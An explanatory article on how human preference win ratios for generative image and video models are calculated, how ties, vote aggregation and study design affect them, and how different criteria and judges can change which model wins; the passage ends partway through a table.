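# Human preference win ratios for comparing generative models

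## What is a human preference win ratio, and how is it calculated?

A human preference win ratio is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one generative model's output to another's, with each tie counting as half a win. A generative model is a program that produces new images, video, text or sound in response to a prompt, which is usually a few words or sentences of text. A ratio of 0.5 means that people prefer each model equally often. Many papers call this figure the "win rate" and give it as a percentage.

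Suppose two image models receive the prompt "a boy under a bee". Model A produces a boy in a meadow with a bee hovering over his head. Model B produces a sharper, better-lit picture, but the boy is leaning over the bee. In a side-by-side comparison, a human judge sees the two pictures together, without the models' names, and answers a question the researchers set beforehand, such as which image follows the prompt better. The judge picks A, picks B or declares a tie. Researchers repeat this over dozens or hundreds of prompts, usually with several judges, and the win ratio summarizes all the answers in one number.

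The criterion is the question the judges answer, and the opponent is the model being compared against. Each prompt makes one test case. In image editing, a test case also includes pictures. For example, one test case in *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, consists of two photographs and an instruction to dress the person in the first photograph in the clothing from the second.

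### Why ask people at all?

Software can score images far more cheaply than people can. The CLIP score, for instance, uses a neural network trained on captioned images to measure how closely a picture matches a caption. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the source of the boy and bee example, points out that scores like this may still be high when a picture has the two the wrong way round, a mistake a person sees at once.

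Newer automatic metrics can still disagree with human judges. *PREEN* (2026) describes a tool that copies the colour style of one photograph onto another. Its default setting scored best on the automatic metrics, but judges asked which result was closer in style to the reference photograph preferred a stronger setting, "Vivid", to the default 73.4% of the time.

Side-by-side comparison is useful for judging matters such as beauty, realism or overall quality, where nobody can look up the answer. When a question has a checkable answer, people can check each model's output separately instead. For example, Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) tested whether image models draw the right number of objects by having people count the objects in each model's images separately.

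### From Thurstone to text-to-image models

The method predates generative models by decades. In "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927), the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone showed how to build a measuring scale using only choices between two things. He assumed that the impression a thing makes on people varies from one occasion to the next. When two things are close together on the scale, their impressions often change order and people's choices split almost evenly, but as the distance grows, the choices become nearly unanimous. The share of choices can therefore be used to estimate the distance. This made it possible to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. In "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs" (1952), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry put forward what is now the usual formula for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, which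 gives each item one strength score and predicts every win ratio from the scores.

Text-to-image researchers adopted both the comparisons and the arithmetic. For *GLIDE* (2021), an early example, OpenAI researchers collected 1,000 comparisons of photorealism and, for most experiments, another 1,000 of how well the images matched their captions. They counted a tie as half a win for each model. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) then gathered a large open dataset of preferences from people who were using an image generator for their own purposes, and evaluated automatic scores against win ratios from human judges. The method has since spread to video. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) uses the term "win ratio" and gives 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie.

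### The formula, and what to do with ties

Let W, T and L be the numbers of wins, ties and losses of model A against its opponent. Then

win ratio = (W + T/2) / (W + T + L)

If model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 25, its win ratio is (45 + 15)/100 = 0.60, since each tie counts as half a win. Its opponent's ratio is 0.40. Much of the formula's appeal is that the two ratios always add up to 1.

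There are two other ways to treat the ties. Dropping them gives 45/70 = 0.643. Keeping them in the total but giving no credit for them gives 45/100 = 0.45, which a reader can mistake for a defeat even though A won almost twice as often as it lost. For example, *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) reports a win rate of 46.9% for its method against a version with one component removed, but the method lost only 33.1% of those comparisons and tied the other 20.0%. With half credit for ties, its win rate is 56.9%.

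Papers name these formulas inconsistently, so a metric's name is little help in identifying its formula. *TeleBoost* (2026), a paper on video generation, uses "WinRate" for the version that leaves out ties and "Preference" for the version that counts each tie as half a win. *HY-WU (Part I)* calls the latter version "win rate". *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026), a paper about text, has the clearest labels. It uses "overall win rate" for W/(W + T + L), "decisive win rate" for W/(W + L), and "half-credit preference" for the formula above.

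How much does the choice matter? A short piece of algebra settles it. If t is the share of comparisons that end in a tie, then

win ratio − 0.5 = (1 − t) × (ratio with ties dropped − 0.5)

Counting each tie as half a win pulls the ratio towards 0.5, more strongly as the share of ties grows. In the example, t is 0.30, so the amount by which A's ratio exceeds 0.5 falls from 0.143 with ties excluded to 0.7 × 0.143 = 0.10. The two versions of the ratio are nearly equal when ties are rare but can differ widely when they are common. Tencent's HY-WU is an add-on that adjusts an image editor's internal weights for each request. Judges comparing the editor Qwen-Image-Edit with and without HY-WU preferred the version with it in 17.7% of cases and the plain version in 4.8%, and saw no difference worth reporting in 77.5%. The win ratio is 56.5% if ties count as half a win and 78.7% if they are excluded.

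Both figures are correct. The higher one shows which model judges favored when they noticed a difference, and the lower one also reflects how rarely they noticed one. The lower one is the safer headline figure because ties are more common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, and found a correlation of −0.575 between how often a pair of models tied and how strongly voters preferred one of them. Discarding ties therefore removes the most votes from the pairs that differ least, and makes those models look further apart than they are. Among the closest tenth of pairs, the distance from an even split was at most 0.133 with ties dropped, but at most 0.105 when each tie counted as half a win for each model.

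The treatment of ties can even change which result ranks first. *TeleBoost* reports human judgments comparing its video model with an open model, Wan2.2, on five criteria. With ties dropped, the model's win ratio was higher for following the prompt (77.39%) than for motion (70.72%). With each tie counted as half a win, motion was slightly ahead, at 62.47% against 62.15%. The order changed because ties were more common on prompt-following. The formula above implies that about 56% of those comparisons were ties, against about 40% of those on motion.

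A tie also means different things in different studies. *RARE* (2026), a paper on generating video scripts, instructed judges to call a tie only if they could not tell the scripts' overall quality apart. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) gave judges separate "tie" and "both bad" buttons, which kept two excellent videos from getting the same label as two broken ones. It calculated its ratings using only the votes that picked a winner.

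Some researchers don't let judges declare a tie, a format called forced choice. In *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026), 120 judges had to pick one video of each pair, and the win rate is the percentage of votes for the new model. Without ties, the formulas give the same result, but judges with no preference still have to choose. If they guess at random, the 30 ties in the example split about 15 to 15 and the result is close to 0.60, but if they lean the same way as the other judges, it rises towards 0.643.

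### Converting one score into another

Many papers print a score that is not a share of wins at all. The most common alternative is the net preference, wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons: (45 − 25)/100, or +20 percentage points. Its neutral value is 0. Conversion needs no further information:

win ratio = (1 + net preference) / 2

This score, too, has several names. Meta reported results for its video model Movie Gen as a "net win rate", according to the newsletter article *Familiar Faces, Synthetic Soundtracks*. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), a paper on AI search, calls it "Net Gain". The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* gives a "relative win rate" of 14.10% over the previous version, from a test with 1,000 prompts and more than 100 judges. The report doesn't include a formula with its description of the test, but it treats 14.10% as a victory, so the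 natural reading is wins minus losses. On that reading, the win ratio is 0.571, and Tencent's "14.10%" from 2025 and "56.5%" from 2026 describe preferences of nearly the same size.

Behind several of these figures lies a labelling scheme that is popular in Chinese laboratories, good/same/bad, or GSB. Judges mark the laboratory's own model as better than the opponent ("good"), equal ("same") or worse ("bad"), so the labels are just wins, ties and losses. The trouble is that "GSB score" can refer to any of three calculations. Tencent's HY-WU team used half ties. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) defines it as 100 times the net preference, and takes the verdicts from a model judge, which is software in the judge's role. The software compares each pair twice with the images in swapped positions, and "same" means that its two verdicts disagreed. The third version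 is a ratio:

(good + same) / (bad + same)

A ratio of 1 favors neither model. In the example, the ratio is 75/55 = 1.36. Kuaishou's Kling team used this ratio in the *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026), about a model that animates characters. *Reg-DPO* (2025) also uses it for video generation.

Ties count in both the numerator and the denominator of this ratio, so without the share of ties, a reader can only calculate a range for the win ratio. Kling's overall score of 3.44 against its competitor Dreamina corresponds to a win ratio of 0.77 if there were no ties, and 0.85 if there were as many ties as the score permits. The scores in that report range from 1.05, for accuracy of motion against Dreamina, to 16.25, for overall preference against Runway Act-Two. The lowest score corresponds to a win ratio between 0.51 and 0.52, which is almost an even split, while the highest means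 that a large majority preferred Kling.

The simplest ratio is wins divided by losses, 45/25 = 1.8. It ignores ties, so it can be converted to and from the share of wins among comparisons that weren't ties, which is 1.8/(1 + 1.8) = 0.643.

| Score | Formula | Neutral value | 45 wins, 30 ties, 25 losses | *HY-WU (Part I)*: 17.7% wins, 77.5% ties, 4.8% losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win ratio (half ties) | (W + T/2)/(W + T + L) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.565 |
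| Ties dropped | W/(W + L) | 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.787 |
| No credit for ties | W/(W + T + L) | varies with ties | 0.45 | 0.177 |
| Net preference | (W − L)/(W + T + L) | 0 | +0.20 | +0.129 |
| Wins per loss | W/L | 1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Good/same/bad ratio | (W + T)/(L + T) | 1 | 1.36 | 1.16 |

Most search results for "win ratio" come from medicine, where the term means wins per loss. Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced it for clinical trials in "The win ratio" (2012). They match patients who received a treatment with patients who did not, and compare each pair on the most serious outcome first, such as which patient died earlier. If that doesn't separate them, they compare a less serious outcome, such as a hospital stay. The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better, divided by the number in which the treated patient did worse. A value of 1 is neutral, so 0.6 is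 a bad result for a drug. It is a good result for an image model, because there the win ratio is the share of comparisons the model wins.

### Counting votes or counting majorities

In practice, several judges usually see the same pair of images, so researchers have to combine their votes.

One way to calculate the ratio is to average all the votes. *Endogenous Reprompting* (2026) does this for its "Human Win Ratio". Six judges compared images by how well they satisfied an instruction while preserving the subject. Each vote scored 1, 0.5 or 0, and the ratio is the mean over all judges and test cases. The other way is to settle each pair by majority first and then calculate the ratio from the settled pairs. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, a pair was settled if at least three of five experts agreed, and a second panel decided the rest. In *RARE*, two matching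 votes out of three decide a pair, and a pair without a majority scores half a point. *SIPO* (2025) counts ties as half and takes a majority vote in two stages, with twelve judges in three groups.

These procedures can give different numbers. If every judge independently prefers model A with probability 0.6 on every pair, averaging the votes gives 0.60, however many judges there are. With three judges per pair, A takes the majority if all three choose it (probability 0.216) or exactly two do (0.432), so the majority ratio is 0.648. With five judges it is 0.683, and with enough judges it approaches 1, even though no judge's preference for A has grown stronger. This happens because the majority ratio measures how often most people prefer A, and here most people prefer A on every pair.

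The inflation comes from disagreement among judges within pairs. If all judges agree on each pair and A wins 60 pairs out of 100, both methods give 0.60. Real studies fall in between, so a measure of agreement among judges helps a reader guess how far apart the two figures would be. Agreement in *RARE* was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the choice of method probably mattered less there than in the imaginary case.

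The two methods can also produce different winners, because a majority count gives a narrow win the same weight as a unanimous one. Suppose five judges each compare the same ten pairs of outputs. Model A wins six pairs by three votes to two, and its opponent wins the other four by five votes to none. A's ratio is 0.60 if we count majorities, but 18/50, or 0.36, if we count votes.

Under a stricter voting rule, the win ratio can depend heavily on how undecided pairs are counted. *TIT-Score* (2025) describes a dataset of images made from long prompts, in which fifteen judges voted on each pair. An image won only if at least eight judges expressed a preference and at least 75% of those chose it. If each judge prefers A with probability 0.6, as before, and none declares a tie, A needs twelve of the fifteen votes to win, which it gets on about 9% of pairs. The opponent wins about 0.2%, and the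 rest are undecided. The win ratio is 0.54 if undecided pairs count as ties and 0.98 if they are dropped. A strict threshold is a sensible way to build a dataset of clear-cut cases, but a poor basis for win ratios that will be compared across studies.

For that purpose, the average of votes is the better default because its expected value does not depend on the number of judges per pair. Taking the majority vote filters out the occasional careless click, but readers can't interpret the resulting ratio without knowing how many judges voted on each pair.

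### What makes two ratios comparable

The counts of wins, ties and losses are the most useful figures a study can report, because every score in the table above can be calculated from them, but none of the scores is enough to recover all three counts. The study should also state whether it counts votes or majorities, how many judges compared each pair, and how it treats pairs that end in a split. Readers also need to know whether judges could declare a tie and what they were told a tie meant. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) comes close to an ideal report. It gives the number of votes, the wins, ties and losses, the share with ties split equally, and the share without ties, along with a range for the latter that allows for sampling error. It also states that every vote counts equally.

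A model's win ratio depends on its opponent. HY-WU's win ratio was as high as 78% against one of the open-source image editors, 55.6% against the commercial model Seedream 4.5, and about 46% against Google's Nano Banana Pro. Ratios from different studies are comparable only if the opponent is the same, down to the version, so some researchers measure every model against one fixed opponent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis via Next-Token Prediction* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used Midjourney v6 as the fixed opponent, with 532 prompts.

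The prompts and the criterion also have to match. In *Imagen 3*, each study compared two models on one question and one set of prompts, with 2,500 ratings spread evenly over the prompts. Changing any of these made a separate study with its own ratio.

A win ratio can also leave out test cases on which a model produced nothing, which is easy to overlook. In *VibeVideoBench*, judges saw only pairs in which both systems had produced a playable video, so a win ratio based on their votes could not reflect failures to produce one. On the benchmark's automatic scores, which can take failures into account, one system dropped from fourth place to seventh when missing videos were counted as zero.

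## How is a side-by-side comparison of images run?

Any step of a side-by-side comparison, from choosing the prompts to recording the votes, can bias the result towards one model, usually by accident. Most of the precautions are easy to take, but designs still vary widely, as four studies show.

*Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) compared SD3-Turbo, a fast image generator from Stability AI, with its competitors. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) ranked four well-known generators. Both authors work for Rapidata, which sells this kind of vote collection, so their paper also advertises the company's service. *FOCUS* (Bill, Simsar and Hofmann, 2025) tested a way to stop image models from muddling several subjects in one picture. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Cisneros-Velarde,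 2025) tested a way to improve quickly generated images by running two processors in parallel.

| Study | Prompts | Images per model for each prompt | Judges | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and colleagues | 128 | 4 | not stated | about 512 per question and opponent |
| Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | 282 | 4 | 144,292 | 703,872 per question |
| Bill and colleagues | 150 | 1 | 50 | 2,000 |
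| Cisneros-Velarde | none (25 image pairs per model) | 1 per pair | 33 | 825 per model |

### Choosing the prompts

A team that writes its own prompts can easily end up with ones that suit its own model. The usual safeguard is to take prompts from a public collection by a mechanical rule. Sauer and colleagues started from PartiPrompts, left out the "Basic" category, which is mostly single words, and took every fourth prompt from the rest. They published all 128 prompts, and the list still includes some very short ones, such as "three green peppers" and the single word "Pneumonoultramicroscopicsilicovolcanoconiosis".

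Bill and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write 150 new prompts, each with two to four subjects. In half of them the subjects resemble each other, like a black bear and a brown bear. The prompts target the weakness that the method is meant to fix, which is a fair way to test it, but the win ratios don't measure how well it handles portraits or landscapes.

With too few prompts, chance can decide which model wins. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues collected ratings of four models' images for 1,000 captions, then repeatedly drew smaller random samples from the results. In small samples, the models' ranking often changed. The paper gives two thresholds for a stable ranking, more than 100 prompts in one place and more than 500 in another. The number needed varies between studies because models whose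 ratings are further apart need fewer prompts.

### Generating the images

Most current image models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A number called the seed determines the noise, so running the same model on the same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture, which may be much better or worse. Someone can therefore make a model win a comparison by choosing which of its pictures to enter.

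Choosing the best of several images can greatly raise a model's win ratio. Suppose two models are equally good, but one team generates four images per prompt and enters the best, while the other model gets a single attempt. Each of the five images is equally likely to be the best, so the first team's win ratio is 0.8. Even picking the better of two images gives 0.67. These figures assume that the team and the judges have the same taste. If they don't, the advantage shrinks. A study should therefore state how it chose the images, and the safest choice is to use the first image each model generates.

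Bill and colleagues set the seed to 0 for every method, which prevented them from hand-picking lucky images. When the methods are versions of the same model, a shared seed also helps judges concentrate on what the new method changed, because both versions start from the same noise and often produce similar images. Cisneros-Velarde also used a shared seed. A shared seed doesn't make images from unrelated models easier to compare, because each model turns the noise into something different.

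The trick also fails when a method changes the content of the picture. Cisneros-Velarde found that this often happened with Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model, and it was hard to see a clear difference in quality. He left that model out of the human study. On the three remaining models, judges chose the new method in 61% to 65% of pairs on average, but its benefit was easiest to see on these models.

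Studies differ in how many images each model makes per prompt. Bill and colleagues used one, in order to collect more votes on each image, but this leaves no way to tell how the result would have changed with a different seed. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen generated four per model and paired each image with the twelve made by the other three models. This gave 96 pairs per prompt and 27,072 in all. Each pair received 26 votes on each question, so every image collected 312 votes per question. This measures very precisely how people see those 4,512 images, but the 300th vote on an image adds almost nothing to what we know about the model that made it. It would have been better to spread the votes over more prompts and more images.

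### Settings, tuning and failed images

A comparison tests a model together with its settings. The Rapidata team ran Stable Diffusion 3 Medium without one of its text encoders, the components that process the prompt, and the model came last on matching the prompt, possibly in part because of the missing encoder. The team also used version 5.2 of the generator Midjourney, although Sauer and colleagues tested against version 6 the same year.

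Uneven tuning is harder to spot. Bill and colleagues compared their method, FOCUS, with three older ones and used automatic scores to choose the best settings for each. In the version that steers a model while it generates, the comparison was fair because every method got the same ten candidate settings. In the version that retrains the model, the published list has six combinations of settings for each older method and up to 135 for FOCUS. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the retrained FOCUS won 57% of its comparisons, and the best of the older methods won 56%. FOCUS had so many more chances to do well that a one-point lead is no reason to prefer it.

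Images can also be corrupted. After finishing their study, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen discovered that Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the 282 prompts were corrupted, and that judges had been voting on bland or senseless pictures. They disclosed this in a footnote, estimated that it affected about 1.5% of comparisons, and called the effect negligible.

The images corrupted by a software error probably didn't affect the overall ranking, but they may be why Stable Diffusion came last. It finished just behind Midjourney on general preference, and the published scores imply that it won 47.8% of comparisons between the two. If judges rejected every corrupted image, Stable Diffusion's win ratio on the sound images would have been about 0.49, using the reported figure of 1.5%. If all four images were bad for each of the 19 prompts, the share of affected comparisons rises to 3.4% and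 the corrected win ratio to about 0.51.

Checking the images before collecting votes would have caught this. If the researchers' own software caused an image to fail, they should generate it again. If the model produced the failed image under normal conditions, they should keep it, because discarding failures favors the model that fails more often.

### Hiding the models and shuffling the sides

Judges shouldn't know which model made which picture. Someone who has read that a model is the best, or who works for the company that built it, may rate its images more favorably. Even with the names removed, an image can reveal which model made it, for instance through its size.

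When Sauer and colleagues compared SD3-Turbo with SDXL-Turbo, they shrank SD3-Turbo's images to 512 pixels a side to match the older model's output. Matching the sizes keeps judges from preferring an image just because it is bigger. It also removes a real advantage, which in this case belonged to their own model, so it made their test stricter. For a customer choosing a product, comparing full-size images would be fairer.

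Position matters as well. Some judges, when bored or undecided, may click on the same side every time. Let b be the share of judgments that go to the left image whatever it shows, and let p be the win ratio among the rest. If model A is always on the left, then

measured win ratio = b + (1 − b) × p

With b = 0.10 and two equally good models, A gets 0.55, a win it did nothing to earn. If each model is on the left half the time, the formula becomes

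measured win ratio = b/2 + (1 − b) × p

and equally good models get 0.50, as they should. Shuffling doesn't remove the bias entirely, though. If judges who are paying attention prefer A 60% of the time, the measured ratio is 0.59, because the careless clicks still dilute the result.

Flipping a coin for each pair is the simplest way to decide which model's image goes on the left, but it works badly in a small study. With 25 pairs, there is about a 23% chance that one model ends up on the same side at least 16 times. It is better to put each model on the left for exactly half the pairs, or to show each pair in one order to half the judges and in the other order to the rest. Software can judge the same pair twice with the sides swapped, but a person might remember their first answer.

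Measuring the bias requires no extra data. When the sides are balanced, the left image should win half the time, and any excess is b/2. A study in which judges chose the left image 55% of the time has b = 0.10. None of the four studies reports this figure, so the size of the bias in them is unknown. Only Cisneros-Velarde mentions shuffling the sides. The other three teams probably shuffled them too, since it is a standard precaution.

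### What judges see and how they answer

Sauer and colleagues put the prompt above the two images and asked, in separate tasks, which image follows the prompt better and which has higher quality and is more pleasing. The quality question began by reminding judges of the prompt. The Rapidata team asked which image judges preferred, which was more plausible and which matched the caption better, but showed the prompt only for the last question. An attractive image that doesn't match the prompt can therefore easily win Rapidata's preference vote. "Quality" win ratios from the two studies would measure slightly different things, and the wording of the questions can also change the result.

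All four studies used forced choice, which Cisneros-Velarde defends as a familiar format known to be reliable for judging image quality. Two of the studies added a tie-breaker for pairs in which both images met the criterion equally well. Bill and colleagues asked judges which image showed all the subjects correctly, and told them to pick the one they liked better visually if both did equally well. Because the votes mix these two criteria, we can't tell how many of FOCUS's wins, 58% of its comparisons in one part of the study, came from showing the subjects correctly and how many from looking nicer. Including a tie button on the first question and asking about looks separately would have separated the two criteria.

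### Recruiting and checking judges

Many studies hire judges through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for a few cents each, and some judges rush. To measure how this affects ratings, Otani and colleagues gave the same task to groups screened in different ways. Judges looked at 100 real photographs and 100 Stable Diffusion images, one at a time, and rated how real each looked on a scale of 1 to 5.

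| Screening | Agreement on realism | Median time per image | Real photos | Generated images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good record on the site | 0.11 | 12 s | 4.78 | 3.81 | 0.97 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 s | 4.43 | 2.83 | 1.60 |
| Also passed a short skills test | 0.37 | 20 s | 4.32 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| "Masters", a status the site awards | 0.53 | 25 s | 4.58 | 2.65 | 1.93 |

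A good record on the site is not enough to make someone a reliable judge. The least screened judges had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, yet their agreement was not far above chance, and they detected only half of the difference that the Masters saw.

Random clicking makes two models look more alike than they are, but it doesn't favor either of them. If a fifth of the votes are random clicks and the other judges prefer model A 60% of the time, the measured win ratio is 0.58 instead of 0.60. A study with careless judges is therefore more likely to miss a real difference than to show a false one, provided that each model appears equally often on the left and right.

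Screening also has drawbacks. The skills test reduced the number of judges and slowed the work, and people can get around a location filter by disguising where they are connecting from.

Rapidata instead checked people as they worked. It reached its judges through mobile apps, included questions with obvious answers, and made anyone who answered suspiciously fast wait five seconds. Sessions of up to three choices took 12.5 seconds on average, or about four seconds per choice if judges made all three. That is probably enough time to react to color and composition, but a judge could easily miss a detail such as a sixth finger. Rapidata doesn't report how many people failed the checks or how well the judges agreed, so it is hard to know how well the system worked. Its clear advantage is that the judges came from 145 countries and cast about 15 votes each on average, so no small group could dominate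 the result.

Smaller studies need an explicit limit on how much each person participates. Otani and colleagues allowed each worker at most 40 ratings in their trial runs and 250 in the main study. Sauer and colleagues let each person take part in only one of their studies, so that habits formed in one wouldn't carry over to another.

### Assigning trials and recording votes

Every prompt should get about the same number of votes. Otherwise, a win ratio that averages all votes gives extra weight to the prompts that came up more often. Sauer and colleagues recruited enough judges to show each prompt four times on average for each question. Some prompts could still have come up six times and others twice, so showing each prompt exactly four times would have been slightly better.

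Judges also need to be spread evenly across the conditions being compared. Bill and colleagues tested a steered and a retrained version of the methods on each of two base models, and gave every judge ten comparisons from each of the four combinations. A judge with unusual taste therefore affects all four results equally. If different people had judged each combination, a difference between the results might only have reflected a difference between the people. Shuffling the order of trials also helps, because judges get tired, and in a fixed order the same pairs would always be judged when they are most tired.

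For each vote, researchers should store the prompt, the two image files and their seeds, which image was on the left, an anonymous code for the judge, the time taken and the answer. Anyone with this record can recalculate the win ratio with a different formula, check for position bias or remove careless judges. Researchers must set the rule for removing judges before they see the results, because otherwise they would be able to change a close result in either direction by choosing whose votes to ignore.

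Raw records also let readers resolve small discrepancies. Cisneros-Velarde reports 33 judges for each of the three models, and gives the share of judges who chose the new method in most pairs. Two of those shares, 91.18% and 76.47%, don't match any whole number of judges out of 33, but they do match 31 and 26 out of 34. An extra judge hardly matters here, but readers can only guess at the explanation because the paper gives percentages without the vote counts.

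### Do papers report enough?

In their 2023 paper, Otani and colleagues also surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from major computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included human evaluation. Of those, 18 gave the number of images or other samples, but just four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how well the judges agreed. Most didn't mention the judges' pay or screening. Without these details, readers of a typical paper couldn't tell how reliable a reported win was.

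Otani and colleagues proposed a standard protocol, with free software to run it and a template for reporting the results. Judges see one image at a time, rather than two side by side, and rate it from 1 to 5, once for realism and once for how well it matches the text. Otani and colleagues accept that comparing two images is easier and gives more consistent answers, but they object that a model can win because its opponent is weak, and that in a fast-moving field the opponents are soon out of date. Ratings of single images at least give a fixed scale. On realism, for example, the best of four models scored 3.09 and real photographs scored 4.49. A win over another model wouldn't show how much room for improvement was left.

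People use rating scales differently. When the labels ran from "very poor" to "very good", agreement between judges on image quality was only 0.18. It rose to 0.39 when judges were asked whether the picture looked like a real photo or an AI-generated one, with a description for each point on the scale. That is still low enough to make comparing ratings between studies risky, since a new group of judges may be more generous than the last. A side-by-side comparison avoids this problem because the same judge sees both images. Researchers who want a fixed reference point can still have one by including real photographs among the images being compared.

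Cisneros-Velarde reviewed six earlier papers from 2022 and 2023 and found that only three gave the number of judges (5, 12 and 50). There was no standard for how much work each judge did. Those papers are too old to show whether the 2023 proposals had any effect, but they fit the same pattern of poor reporting.

A handful of newer papers suggest that authors now describe the set-up of a study more fully than they used to but still rarely give evidence about the quality of the votes, though so few papers can't prove a trend. Bill and colleagues give the number of judges, the number of choices each one made, the seed, the exact instructions and a screenshot of the voting page. Cisneros-Velarde also prints the instructions. Neither reports agreement among the judges, how the judges were found or what they were paid. Sauer and colleagues don't give the number of judges. The main text of *SIPO*,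 in a version from May 2026, attributes its human rankings to "multiple annotators" and refers readers to the supplement for more. Among the papers discussed earlier, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 report lacks a formula for its score, but *RARE* gives a figure for agreement.

### What changes for image editing

Judges comparing image editors need to see the original picture. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (Chiranjeev, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one editor, instructed to remove a teddy bear from a photo, also removed the child next to it. The result might look perfectly good to a judge who had never seen the original.

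Judges also have to weigh how well the editor carried out the instruction against how well it left everything else alone. An editor that returns the photo untouched changes nothing it shouldn't, but it fails to carry out the instruction. If judges answer only one overall question, each decides privately how much weight to give each demand, and the win ratio can't show whether a model lost because it did too little or too much.

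Chiranjeev and colleagues therefore asked about each quality separately. They showed 30 judges 30 randomly chosen images, each with the editing instruction and the edits made by four models. Judges picked the best model for following the instruction, for preserving the rest of the picture and for image quality. The team's own model, IABEdit, was chosen most often on all three, with 50.00%, 29.83% and 37.58% of the choices, respectively.

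These percentages are each model's share of first choices among four models, not win ratios. An even split would be 25%, so 50% is a strong result and 29.83% is only a narrow lead. The shares can't be converted exactly into win ratios. On image quality, the second-placed model, SuperEdit, got 31.45%. When judges chose either IABEdit or SuperEdit as best, we know which of the two they preferred. In 30.97% of cases, however, they chose one of the other two models, and nobody recorded how they would have ranked IABEdit against SuperEdit. IABEdit's win ratio against SuperEdit could therefore be anything from 0.38 to 0.69. Picking the best of four saves time, but a study that needs to know whether one editor beats another should show judges only those two edits, next to the original.

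## Does the question asked, or the choice of judges, change the winner?

Both the question and the choice of judges can change the winner. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that one image model beat three others when judges compared pictures side by side, but lost to the same three when judges marked the words in each prompt that the picture failed to match. Both tasks used the same prompts and images, and both measured how well an image followed its prompt.

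### The usual criteria

Following the prompt is the narrowest of the common criteria, but judges can still assess it in different ways. Wiles and colleagues showed judges the prompt and asked "Which image is more consistent?" In *TIT-Score*, which tests very long prompts, judges first checked for the main subjects, setting and actions, then for details such as positions, style and mood. If one image is missing the dog that is its main subject and another has three wrong colors, the image without the dog loses under this procedure, while the question alone leaves each judge to decide which error is worse.

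Visual quality is how good the picture looks, regardless of the prompt. Realism is whether it could pass for a photograph, which can conflict with following the prompt. For example, Wiles and colleagues used the prompt "A cartoon of a cat by Goya", and a judge choosing the more realistic image would favor a model that ignored the word "cartoon". Preserving a source image matters only in editing. Judges asked for their overall preference decide for themselves how to weigh these criteria.

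The same label can also cover different questions. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared AI-made posters, logos, flyers and other graphics on nine criteria, two of which were called "typography". One covered craft, such as font choice and spacing, and the other covered whether the words in the brief appeared with the right spelling. The published figures imply that two designers picked the same image 56% of the time on craft and 61% on correctness. Different designers judged the two criteria, on different prompts, but it makes sense that people agree more about spelling than about fonts.

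### One question for everything

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, needed human choices to train a program that gives any image a single quality score, so they asked judges one overall question. It tells judges to weigh detail, text, artistry, aesthetics and "other dimensions", and then choose the image they prefer. A tip adds "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Guidelines elsewhere in the paper list the dimensions as match with the prompt, visual appeal and coherence, and neither list gives weights. In two examples from the supplement, judges took 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on average to decide.

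As in image editing, a combined question hides why a model won. The weight that judges give each quality can even change the winner. Suppose model A follows the prompt better in 70% of pairs, and its opponent looks better in 70%. Let w be the share of judgments in which following the prompt decides the vote, with looks deciding the rest. Then

A's win ratio = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × (1 − w)

A wins with a ratio of 0.60 if w is 0.75 but loses with 0.40 if w is 0.25, even though the images are the same. Nobody records w, and it can't be inferred from the result, because A would also have a ratio of 0.60 if it had won 60% of pairs on both criteria.

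That may be acceptable for training an all-round scorer. A team that wants to know what to fix in its model should ask separate questions about the same images. Zhu and colleagues used different prompts for each criterion, so even their nine sets of answers can't show which quality drove the designers' overall preference.

### Four ways to judge the same images

Wiles and colleagues at Google tested four image models: Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Half of their 2,000 prompts came from existing collections. They generated most of the other half with a language model, to cover skills such as counting and drawing text, each at several levels of difficulty.

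Forty judges used four methods to give about 108,000 answers in 2,675 hours, or about a minute and a half per answer. In the first method, they rated how consistent an image was with its prompt on a five-point scale. In word marking, they clicked on the words in the prompt that the image failed to match. In the question method, they answered questions that software had generated from the prompt, such as whether there is a horse in the picture. In the side-by-side comparison, they chose between two models' images, and the majority of three votes decided the result. Judges could answer "unsure" in all four methods.

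Imagen's results on the prompts from existing collections depended heavily on the method. The table counts a difference as a win or a loss only if equal models would produce a difference that large less than 0.1% of the time.

| Imagen against | Side by side | Questions | Five-point scale | Word marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
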